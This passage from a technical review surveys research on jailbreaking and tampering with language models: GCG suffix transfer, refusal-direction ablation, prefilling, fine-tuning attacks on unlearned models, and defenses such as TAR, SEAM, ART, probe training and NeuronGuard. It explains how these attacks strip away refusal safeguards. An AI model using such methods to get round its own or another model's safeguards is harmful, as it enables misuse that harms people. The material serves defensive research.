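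Instead of comparing whole models, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, asked what a successful suffix does to a model's activations. They generated 100 GCG suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests on four models, then tried each suffix on the other requests. For each combination, they measured the suffix push

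$$\Delta = a_{\text{request}}\cdot v - a_{\text{request+suffix}}\cdot v,$$

where $a$ is an activation and $v$ is the refusal direction. A suffix that lowers the component along $v$ from 5 to 2 has a push of 3.

A larger push predicted success in all four models. With the other measured features at their averages, an increase of one standard deviation multiplied the odds of success by about 21 in Qwen2.5-3B and 3 in Llama-3.2-1B. Push also predicted which Llama suffixes would work on Qwen. Too few Qwen suffixes worked on Llama to give a clear result. The analysis accounted for many observations sharing a request or suffix.

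This links prompt attacks to directional ablation, since both reduce the activation along the refusal direction. However, the reduction might be an effect of the model complying rather than a cause. Ball and colleagues therefore changed GCG to favor suffixes that reduce this activation more. On Llama, average attack success rose from 1.4% to 2.1% at the best setting, but fell to about 1% when the preference was strongest. The reduction seems to contribute to an attack's success, but it is far from sufficient.

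### Why a failed transfer is weak evidence of robustness

An attack that works on one network can fail on another that is equally fragile. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* for networks that compute the same function but whose activations are rotated relative to each other. Suppose one network has the activation (5, 2) and reads only the first number, so its output is 5. The other has the activation (−2, 5) and reads only the second number, so it also outputs 5. Subtracting (3, 0) lowers the first network's output to 2 but leaves the second's at 5. An attacker who rebuilds the attack for the second network can lower its output to 2 as well by subtracting (0, 3).

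With a random rotation in $H$ dimensions, the transferred attack has on average only about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}$$

of its original effect, ignoring sign. For 4,096 dimensions this is 1.2%, and half the time the change goes in the wrong direction. A text prompt would transfer perfectly, because both networks give the same output for every input.

Gupta and colleagues tested this on language models with soft prompts, which are trainable vectors placed before the request. Soft prompts built on one model mostly failed on independently developed models of the same width. They transferred consistently among 13 versions of one 3-billion-parameter Llama model, which the team made by fine-tuning the model on three datasets and saving checkpoints. The average cosine similarity between activations was above 0.9 for these versions and below 0.05 for the independent models.

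CKA was above 0.99 among the Llama versions, but it also reached 0.99 for some independent pairs. CKA doesn't change when one model's activations rotate, so it can't detect the alignment that an activation attack needs. A similarity score that predicts whether text prompts transfer may therefore be a poor predictor of whether soft prompts do.

An attacker can also design attacks to transfer from a pretrained model to a fine-tuned version of it. *One Leak Away* (2025) reports that the pretrained model's activations linearly encode whether an attack will transfer, and uses this to build attacks that do.

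The *AnchorRep* defense shows that transferred and rebuilt attacks can have very different success rates. It trains a LoRA adapter to make a model's activations on harmful prompts less like those of another model, with additional loss terms that encourage refusal and preserve ordinary answers. Across five defended models, transferred GCG suffixes worked at most 1.1% of the time. On Mistral-7B, the defense reduced their success rate from 36% to 1.1%.

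Wertheizer and colleagues then rebuilt five kinds of attack with full access to each defended model. The defense lowered success in 21 of the 25 combinations of attack and model and raised it in none, so it did provide some protection. But an attack that optimizes the vectors representing the input still succeeded 40% to 88% of the time on the two 14-billion-parameter models. On Llama-3-8B, an attack that searches for new ways to frame the request succeeded 42% of the time, compared with 50% without the defense. Testing only transferred suffixes would have made all five models seem almost immune to attack.

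*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) makes the same argument about defenses in general. It fully or substantially broke 12 published defenses by adapting attacks to each one, and it criticizes the common practice of testing defenses against a fixed set of old jailbreaks. Kumar and colleagues used both fixed and adapted attacks. They reused GCG suffixes built on the original models and re-optimized three other attacks against each trained model. Their curriculum lowered the average success rate of each attack.

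### General weakness and blind spots

*Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) ran 30 attacks on ten models and gives mixed evidence on whether a single property determines vulnerability to all attacks. If one did, every attack would rank the models in the same order. Every attack succeeded against GPT-3.5-Turbo at least 50% of the time, and the average success rate was 78.8%. But some models with low average attack success rates still failed badly under a few attacks. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) likewise reports that the most effective attack differed between targets.

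There is better evidence for a general tendency when the type of attack stays the same. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, gave 79 models 2,622 prompts, most of them harmful. One of their predictors was a Rasch model, which gives each language model $i$ one susceptibility $s_i$ and each prompt $j$ one difficulty $d_j$:

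$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_i - d_j)}}.$$

If a model's susceptibility is 1 and a prompt's difficulty is 0, the predicted chance of success is 73%. The formula implies that the same prompts are most likely to succeed against every model. Given a new model's answers to only five prompts, the formula predicted the model's overall attack success rate with an average error of 12.5 percentage points. Adding data on how similar the model's answers were to other models' answers reduced the error to 10.8 points.

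This suggests that models vulnerable to requests about one kind of harm tend to be vulnerable to requests about other kinds. It doesn't show that models vulnerable to prompts are also vulnerable to fine-tuning, because all the tests used prompts from one collection. The scoring counted any answer without a refusal phrase as a successful attack, although a language model judge produced similar rankings.

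### Eleven attacks on 65 models

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, compared prompt attacks with attacks on activations and weights. They used eight unlearning methods to try to remove dangerous biology knowledge from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They took eight checkpoints from each method and added one public model, for a total of 65 models.

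Five of the attacks changed the prompt. The other six tampered with the model by perturbing its input vectors or intermediate activations, pruning weights, fine-tuning on harmless text with LoRA, or fine-tuning on biology papers, either with LoRA or by updating all the weights. Each attack was scored by how much it raised accuracy on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of dangerous biology knowledge. The original model scored 70%, and guessing would score about 25%. The table gives accuracy for the best checkpoint from each method.

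| Unlearning method | Before attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 25% | 27% | 67% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| RMU + LAT | 32% | 39% | 64% |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |
| PB&J | 31% | 32% | 64% |

Representation rerouting resisted prompt attacks better than RMU but resisted tampering worse. Prompt attacks produced a gain of 2 points on representation rerouting and 8 on RMU, while tampering produced gains of 40 and 31 points, respectively. TAR looks robust to both kinds of attack, but its models could barely write fluent text.

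To look for patterns across all 65 models, Che and colleagues put the gains in a table with one row per model and one column per attack, then applied PCA. They gave more weight to models with a high unlearning score, which is

$$\frac{\text{fall in WMDP-Bio accuracy} - \text{fall in general ability}}{\text{largest possible fall in WMDP-Bio accuracy}}.$$

Representation rerouting lowered WMDP-Bio accuracy by 44 of a possible 45 points and general ability by 1 point, so its score was (44 − 1)/45, or 0.96. TAR scored only 0.09.

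Three components explained 89% of the variation. If the eleven attacks were unrelated and had equal spread, three components would explain about 27%, or somewhat more by chance. Attacks with similar methods clustered together. Success rates for the different prompt attacks correlated with one another at 0.78 to 0.97, while tampering attacks were less closely related. Pruning and harmless fine-tuning behaved like the prompt attacks that don't use gradients. The two kinds of fine-tuning on biology papers differed more from each other than prompt attacks did from attacks on activations.

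### Predicting an attack that nobody has tried

Che and colleagues suggest that evaluators could use tampering to anticipate prompt attacks that don't exist yet. In 64 of the 65 models, the stronger of the two biology fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much accuracy as the best prompt attack. The UK AI Security Institute also supplied a private attack that most of the team couldn't see. Fine-tuning matched or beat this attack on 60 models.

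The most successful attack may not predict how well the others work. If fine-tuning returned every model to 65% accuracy, it would give a cautious estimate of the worst case but couldn't show which models resist prompts best. Pruning and harmless fine-tuning were more useful for ranking models because their success still correlated with that of the private attack.

The team also tested whether tampering results improve predictions of the most successful prompt attack. With four attacks as predictors, the reported fit rose from $r = 0.77$ to 0.83 when tampering attacks could be included. The paper's main text uses $r$, the symbol for a correlation, but its appendix describes the comparison in terms of $R^2$, the share of variation explained. That share rose from 59% to 69% if the figures are correlations, or from 77% to 83% if they are already $R^2$.

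Each figure comes from the best combination found, which favors the larger set of attacks. With one of the six prompt attacks held out, there are 5 ways to choose four of the remaining prompt attacks, but 330 ways to choose four when the six tampering attacks are included. Some of the improvement could come from having more combinations to try. Che and colleagues argue that the test nevertheless understates the value of tampering, since future attacks may differ from current prompts more than those prompts differ from one another. Tampering didn't consistently improve predictions of the average prompt attack.

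Fine-tuning reversed most of the unlearning within 16 steps, according to the paper, although its list of settings includes runs of 25 and 50 steps. A single step on 64 harmless biology papers raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. That is too little training to teach the subject again, so the models had probably kept most of the knowledge.

### Why the correlations may not reveal one safety property

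All 65 models come from the same base model, and 64 are checkpoints from eight training procedures. Neighboring checkpoints have nearly the same weights, so the sample is closer to eight or nine independent models than to 65. Che and colleagues acknowledge that the data points aren't independent and don't treat their p-values as formal tests.

Differences in headroom can also make unrelated attacks look related. A checkpoint that still answers 65% of the questions correctly can regain only about 5 points, while one that has fallen to 25% can regain 45. Every attack will tend to produce larger gains on the second checkpoint, even if each attack exploits a different weakness. Weighting by unlearning score reduces the influence of early checkpoints but doesn't remove the problem. A better measure would be the share of lost accuracy that an attack recovers. For example, a rise from 25% to 45%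 recovers 20 of the 45 points lost.

The 89% also depends on how widely each attack's gains vary. The paper describes centering the gains but not scaling them to equal spread. Suppose two attacks have gains with a standard deviation of 20 points and the other nine have a standard deviation of 4. The total variance would be 2 × 400 + 9 × 16 = 944, and three components would explain 816/944, or 86%, even if all eleven attacks were unrelated. The high correlations among prompt attacks show that those attacks have something in common, but the 89% alone doesn't show that tampering exploits the same weakness.

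For GCG and AutoPrompt, another gradient-guided attack, the reported gains are normally averages over attacks built on the model being tested and attacks transferred from other models. This probably understates what a prompt attack rebuilt for that model could do, which makes it easier for fine-tuning to outperform prompt attacks, as it did in 64 of 65 cases.

Restoring an unlearned model's ability to answer correctly is different from ending refusal, because a model that refuses may already know the answer. Che and colleagues therefore ran a similar experiment on nine versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, eight trained to refuse and one trained to comply with everything. They scored the harmful answers with StrongREJECT.

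Three components explained 96% of the variation, but with nine models there can be at most eight components. The top three would therefore explain at least 37.5% of the variation however little the attacks had in common. The model trained to comply was also very different from the rest, and one such model can have a large effect in a group this small.

Fine-tuning beat the best prompt attack on eight of the nine models, but there was no clear correlation between the success of tampering and the success of prompt attacks. The exception was Cascade, a proprietary attack from Haize Labs that works over several turns of conversation. Tampering success correlated with Cascade's success but did not usually exceed it.

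The 96% is therefore much weaker evidence for a common property behind refusal than it appears. Testing more independently trained models would help, but only if the attacks leave enough variation between models to compare, which TamperBench's strongest attacks did not.

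## When training improves one measure, do the others improve?

Correlations across models are hard to interpret because the models differ in many ways at once. Training experiments test more directly whether two metrics track the same property. If they do, training that improves a model's score on one should improve its score on the other, even if the training never involved the attack used to measure the other. Qi and colleagues' recovery training fits this prediction. It taught a model to refuse after a harmful opening, and suffix attacks and harmful fine-tuning also became less successful.

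If the second score doesn't improve, the training may have raised the first score without strengthening the property it usually reflects. In the hypothetical 40-layer model, suppose training makes every layer add 1 unit along a second direction too, and the model now refuses if either total exceeds 20. Deleting the original direction no longer stops refusal, because the second direction acts as a backup. But an attacker can still stop refusal by retraining the last layer to add −25 along both directions, which lowers each total to 14.

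Improvement on both scores can also mislead, because any extra refusal training may improve several scores, and so may damage to the model's abilities. Experimenters therefore need a control copy of the model that received ordinary refusal training, as well as the usual test of general ability.

### Defenses against fine-tuning

In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav tested two defenses against fine-tuning on attacks that involve no training. One of them, TAR, simulates fine-tuning attacks while it trains the model. It runs several steps of a harmful attack, measures how strongly the attacked model prefers harmful answers to refusals, and changes the original weights $\theta$ to reduce that preference:

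$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TAR}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(f_{\text{attack}(\theta)})\big].$$

The other defense, SEAM, tries to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model. Part of its loss is the cosine similarity between the gradients for harmful and ordinary answers:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SD}}(\theta) = \cos\big(\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{harmful}},\ \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{ordinary}}\big).$$

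Suppose the loss on harmful answers has gradient (1, 0) and the loss on ordinary answers has gradient (−0.8, 0.6), so the cosine between them is −0.8. An attacker who moves the weights by (−0.1, 0) lowers the loss on harmful answers by about 0.1 but raises the loss on ordinary answers by about 0.08.

The table gives attack success rates for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on three sets of harmful requests.

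| Requests | Model | No attack | Prefilling | Abliteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | Original | 13% | 20% | 85% |
| | SEAM | 2% | 6% | 73% |
| | TAR | 5% | 9% | 26% |
| AdvBench | Original | 5% | 10% | 97% |
| | SEAM | 0% | 7% | 96% |
| | TAR | 4% | 13% | 62% |
| HarmBench | Original | 7% | 11% | 97% |
| | SEAM | 1% | 10% | 93% |
| | TAR | 29% | 27% | 33% |

Abliteration raised attack success on the SEAM model from 2% to 73% on BeaverTails and from 0% to 96% on AdvBench. On the TAR model, it raised attack success from 5% to 26% on BeaverTails and from 4% to 62% on AdvBench. Neither defense is safe against abliteration, but compared with the original model under the same attack, SEAM helped only slightly and TAR helped a lot.

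The abliteration figures count a request as broken if any of 96 edits (32 layers, each at three strengths) works on it, whereas the unattacked model is tested only once per request. Kuo and colleagues therefore also tested the attack with fewer edits per request. Against SEAM, a single edit chosen in advance on separate requests worked on 58% of BeaverTails requests and 84% of AdvBench requests, so SEAM is vulnerable even to one edit. Against TAR, the same procedure worked on 30% of AdvBench requests but only 6% of BeaverTails requests, barely above the 5% without an attack. Most of the rise to 26% on BeaverTails with all 96 edits therefore came from having many tries.

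The experiment with smaller budgets also gives different results for the full set of 96 edits against TAR. The rate is again 26% on BeaverTails, but 68% instead of 62% on AdvBench and 77% instead of 33% on HarmBench. Five random edits from the same 96 already reached 52% on HarmBench, so the 33% looks wrong and TAR's apparent strength on that benchmark is doubtful.

TAR also made the model much less capable. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test on which guessing scores 25%, was 68.0% for the original model, 63.0% for SEAM and 47.4% for TAR. TAR lost nearly half of the original model's margin over guessing, so some of its low harm scores may reflect reduced ability, as in Che and colleagues' tests of TAR.

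Which defense looks better also depends on the model. In Qwen models of 1 to 2 billion parameters, abliteration succeeded on 16% of BeaverTails requests with SEAM and 26% with TAR, whereas in Llama the rate was lower with TAR. In Gemma, abliteration succeeded on 80% of requests with SEAM and 76% with TAR. SEAM made Qwen more vulnerable to prefilling, which succeeded 34% of the time, compared with 27% on the original model.

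### Training against abliteration

Kuo and colleagues then built abliteration into training with a method called abliteration-resistant tuning (ART). ART computes a refusal direction at every layer and finds the layer where deleting that direction makes harmful answers most probable. It updates the original weights to make harmful answers less probable after that deletion, and also trains the unedited model on safe answers.

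They compared ART with the other defenses under abliteration and under a fine-tuning attack that trained each model for 20 passes over 1,000 examples, 10% of them harmful. The attack success rates below are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Defense | Fine-tuning attack | Abliteration |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6% | 99% |
| SEAM | 73.4% | 98% |
| TAR | 50.4% | 83% |
| ART | 76.8% | 65% |
| SEAM and ART | 73.6% | 78% |
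| TAR and ART | 43.0% | 67% |

ART cut the success of abliteration by 34 points but did not change the success of fine-tuning. This is good evidence that a model can become harder to abliterate without becoming harder to fine-tune. TAR improved both scores, but the model suffered a large loss of ability. SEAM provides little evidence about whether the two kinds of resistance go together, because it hardly reduced the success of fine-tuning, the attack it was meant to stop.

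Attack success rates also depend heavily on how they are measured. Abliteration succeeded against TAR on 83% of BeaverTails requests in this experiment and 26% in the main comparison. This experiment used a different judge and held-out requests, and it isn't clear how much each contributed to the difference.

In Gemma-3-1B, ART lowered the success rate of abliteration from 93% to 49%, and also lowered that of prefilling from 20% to 5%. But the model's refusal rate on harmless instructions rose from 0% to 11%, so some of the improvement may come from a greater tendency to refuse anything.

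### Training against probes

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) trains models on their activations instead of their answers. It starts with models that comply with harmful requests, including an abliterated version of Llama 3 8B Instruct. At each step, the model writes answers, a probe gives every token a score $z$ that is positive if it classifies the token as harmful, and a LoRA update lowers the loss

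$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|}\sum_{t \in \mathcal{T}} \max\big(0,\ 1 + z(h_t)\big) + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}.$$

Here $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of answer tokens, and the last term limits changes to ordinary answers. A token contributes 1.5 to the sum if it scores 0.5, and nothing if it scores −1 or lower.

With a fixed probe, this loss fell to zero, but the models' harm scores (on StrongREJECT's scale from 0 to 1) stayed above 0.40. The activations for harmful and harmless answers had moved together across the probe's boundary. Training therefore improved the score it targeted without much improving the behavior.

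Updating the probes after every step worked much better. The most effective version on Llama used 16 probes at once to read nonlinear features of the activations. The table compares its average harm scores on 40 requests with those of the standard Llama 3 8B Instruct.

| Attack | Standard Llama 3 8B Instruct | Trained against updated probes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| GCG suffix | 0.10 | 0.07 |
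| Prefilling | 0.59 | 0.07 |
| Abliteration | 0.76 | 0.17 |
| Fine-tuning on harmless data | 0.12 | 0.83 |
| Fine-tuning on 20% harmful data | 0.86 | 0.66 |

In the abliteration experiment, the trained model's score rose from 0.13 to 0.17 after the attack, while the standard model's rose from 0.09 to 0.76. Without an attack, the trained model's score ranged from 0.05 to 0.13 across the paper's experiments, so its 0.04 increase means little.

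This resistance may depend on how the attack searched for an edit. The attack used Heretic, which tried 200 settings and kept the one that left the fewest refusals, within a limit on how far the edit could change the model's other outputs. But models trained against updated probes explicitly refused at most 1% of harmful requests, and instead reinterpreted the request or produced unusable text. When asked how to make a bomb, for example, one model gave a recipe for a "bomb dish" of chicken fajitas. Heretic therefore had almost no refusals to reduce, and the number of refusals could barely distinguish a good edit from a useless one. A search that rewarded harmful answers might find a more effective edit.

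The fine-tuning attacks used 400 conversations and 75 steps. When all the conversations were harmless, the trained model's harm score rose from 0.09 to 0.83, while the standard model's stayed at 0.12. This may be because the probe training was only a small update to an abliterated model, and further fine-tuning overrode it. The paper mentions this possibility but doesn't test it. One test would be to give the same abliterated model ordinary refusal training through an update of similar size, then fine-tune it on the same harmless conversations.

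When 20% of the conversations were harmful, the trained model was less harmful than the standard one. Which model seems more robust to fine-tuning therefore depends on the data.

Training lowered the harm score from 0.76 to 0.05 but hardly changed the accuracy of newly fitted linear probes. A probe fitted to the abliterated starting model had an AUROC of 0.89, and one fitted after training had an AUROC of 0.87. As in the earlier probing experiments, probe accuracy was a poor indicator of behavior.

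### Spreading refusal across neurons

In *NeuronGuard*, Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) tried to make refusal more diffuse while fine-tuning a model on an ordinary task. They fit a linear classifier to each layer to distinguish harmful from harmless requests, then switched off the 5% of neurons with the largest positive weights. They trained the model to refuse harmful requests both with and without these neurons, and added a consistency term that penalized differences between the output probabilities in the two cases. They repeated the search every 200 steps to switch off any neurons that had taken over the role of the earlier ones.

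They tested five prompt attacks and NeuroStrike, which finds and prunes safety neurons. The table gives attack success for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after it learned to classify the sentiment of film reviews.

| Safety training | Prompt attacks | Neuron pruning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15–35% | 89% |
| Refusal training only | 7–11% | 71% |
| NeuronGuard without the consistency term | 9–13% | 78% |
| Full NeuronGuard | 0–1% | 4% |

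Ordinary refusal training more than halved the success rate of every prompt attack but reduced pruning's by only 18 points. Full NeuronGuard greatly improved resistance to both. Gao and colleagues attribute their results to the remaining neurons learning to carry refusal, but this can't be the whole explanation, because without the consistency term, training with neurons switched off did no better than ordinary refusal training.

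The pruning test also resembles the training, since both involve finding neurons that distinguish harmful from harmless requests. Gao and colleagues therefore tried two adapted attacks. One repeated the search and pruning for five rounds and succeeded 9% of the time. The other used a nonlinear classifier to find the neurons and succeeded 5% of the time. These low success rates are encouraging, but both attacks still work by deleting neurons.

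Their mathematical guarantee is less persuasive. If a layer has $s$ safety neurons and an attacker can exploit each one with independent probability $\alpha$, the chance of exploiting at least one is $1-(1-\alpha)^s$. If training switches off a fraction $\rho$ of them, the chance becomes

$$1-(1-\alpha)^{(1-\rho)s}.$$

With 20 neurons and $\alpha = 0.1$, switching off 80% of them lowers the chance from 88% to 34%. The proof assumes an attacker can't use those neurons because they are off, but the released model runs with them on.

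Gao and colleagues report no tests of directional ablation, prefilling or later fine-tuning. They also don't report how often the model refuses harmless requests, so attack success could be low partly because the model refuses indiscriminately. The model stayed accurate on the tasks they trained it for (92% on film reviews, compared with 93% without the defense), but these tasks have a fixed format and may not reveal whether it refuses ordinary questions.

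### Spreading refusal across an answer

*An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (2025) proposes that abliteration works because ordinary refusals are short and alike, so it trains models on longer ones. Each contains a neutral overview of the topic, followed by the refusal and a short ethical explanation.

After this training, abliteration lowered the refusal rate from 100% to 92.7% in Llama-2-7B, to 90.9% in Qwen2.5-3B and to 96.7% in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Young reports that abliteration succeeds 70% to 80% of the time with ordinary refusals. Abliteration still lowered MMLU accuracy by about 5 points in Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-1.5B.

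Longer refusals may resist abliteration because the refusal itself can start later in the answer. Attackers usually compute the refusal direction from activations at the end of the prompt, and these may contain less information about the refusal if the answer opens with a neutral overview. An attacker who used activations from the point where the refusal starts might find a better direction.

The main comparison measures refusal, coherence, MMLU and perplexity only before and after abliteration, so it doesn't test whether the training helps against other attacks. The closest evidence on fine-tuning comes from Zhang and colleagues, who got mixed results with request-specific refusals. Those refusals were also longer than the stock ones.

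### Making safety less linear

In *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment*, Teo, Nguyen and Abdullaev (2025) tried to remove the linear structure that ablation exploits. They argue that wide networks represent abstract concepts as directions, and that compressing the activations should disrupt this representation. They used two methods, both of which include further refusal training. The first uses a random projection to halve the number of values that one attention head in Llama-2-7B uses to compare tokens. The second adds a bottleneck after the first layer that compresses the residual stream from 4,096 numbers to 2,048 and expands it again.

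The table gives the share of answers rated unsafe after directional ablation.

| Model | Original | Extra refusal training only | Random projection | Bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 83% | 28% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma-1.1-7B | 68% | 29% | 6% | 18% |
| Qwen2-7B | 84% | 36% | 1% | 22% |

Extra refusal training accounts for much of the improvement in resistance to ablation, but compression increased it further in every model. Llama did not become more resistant to a GCG suffix attack, which succeeded 42% of the time on the original model, 53% with the random projection and 43% with the bottleneck.

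Researchers have reason to expect resistance to abliteration and resistance to prompt attacks to be linked. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026) proposes another defense against abliteration and also tests it against GCG and two other prompt attacks, because earlier work suggests that many jailbreaks suppress the same direction that abliteration deletes. Ball and colleagues' results with suffixes support this link. However, a defense against deleting the direction can leave other ways for a suffix to work.

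It isn't clear that the number of dimensions explains the results. Teo and colleagues use a bound on Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well a set of classifiers can fit random labels. For linear classifiers with $D$ inputs and $N$ examples, the bound is proportional to

$$\sqrt{D/N}.$$

Halving $D$ lowers this by 29%. But harmful and harmless requests could still be perfectly separable along a single line, and the random projection does not narrow the residual stream. Linear probes did become less accurate in Llama and Gemma, and slightly less accurate in Qwen, which fits the idea that compression made safety less linear.

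Compression also made the models less useful. The random projection cut Llama's accuracy on school mathematics from 24.3% to 1.9%, and the model refused 28% of harmless instructions even without an attack. The bottleneck reduced Llama's accuracy only to 21.1%, but cut Qwen's from 82.0% to 27.8%. The attack experiments tested steering, ablation and GCG, but not later fine-tuning or prefilling.

### Targets and outcomes compared

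Each pair in the table gives the attack's result on a comparison model and then on the trained model. The results are success rates, except in the row for updated probes, which uses harm scores. A dash means the comparisons above include no result.

| Training | Aimed at | Prompt attacks | Prefilling | Directional ablation | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAM | Fine-tuning | – | 20% → 6% | 99% → 98% | 77% → 73% |
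| TAR | Fine-tuning | – | 20% → 9% | 99% → 83% | 77% → 50% |
| ART | Abliteration | – | 20% → 5% | 99% → 65% | 77% → 77% |
| Updated probes | Harmful activations | 0.10 → 0.07 | 0.59 → 0.07 | 0.76 → 0.17 | Harmless data: 0.12 → 0.83; 20% harmful: 0.86 → 0.66 |
| NeuronGuard | Neuron pruning (89% → 4%) | 15–35% → 0–1% | – | – | – |
| Extended refusals | Abliteration | – | – | 70–80% → under 10% | – |
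| Random projection | Steering and ablation | 42% → 53% | – | 83% → 0% | – |
| Bottleneck | Steering and ablation | 42% → 43% | – | 83% → 0% | – |

Resistance to fine-tuning is the measure least likely to improve as a side effect. ART left it unchanged, and training against probes made the model far more vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmless data. Two earlier results also support this. Harmless fine-tuning removed most of the extra depth from the Gemma model trained to refuse mid-answer, and raising the effective rank of Nakamura's small network didn't reliably protect its safety. Qi and colleagues' recovery training is a partial exception.

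The most useful missing result may be directional ablation on NeuronGuard. If deleting one direction still stopped the model from refusing, even though it withstands repeated pruning, its safety would be diffuse across neurons but concentrated in activation space. The 40-layer model's safety is similarly diffuse in only one respect, across layers.
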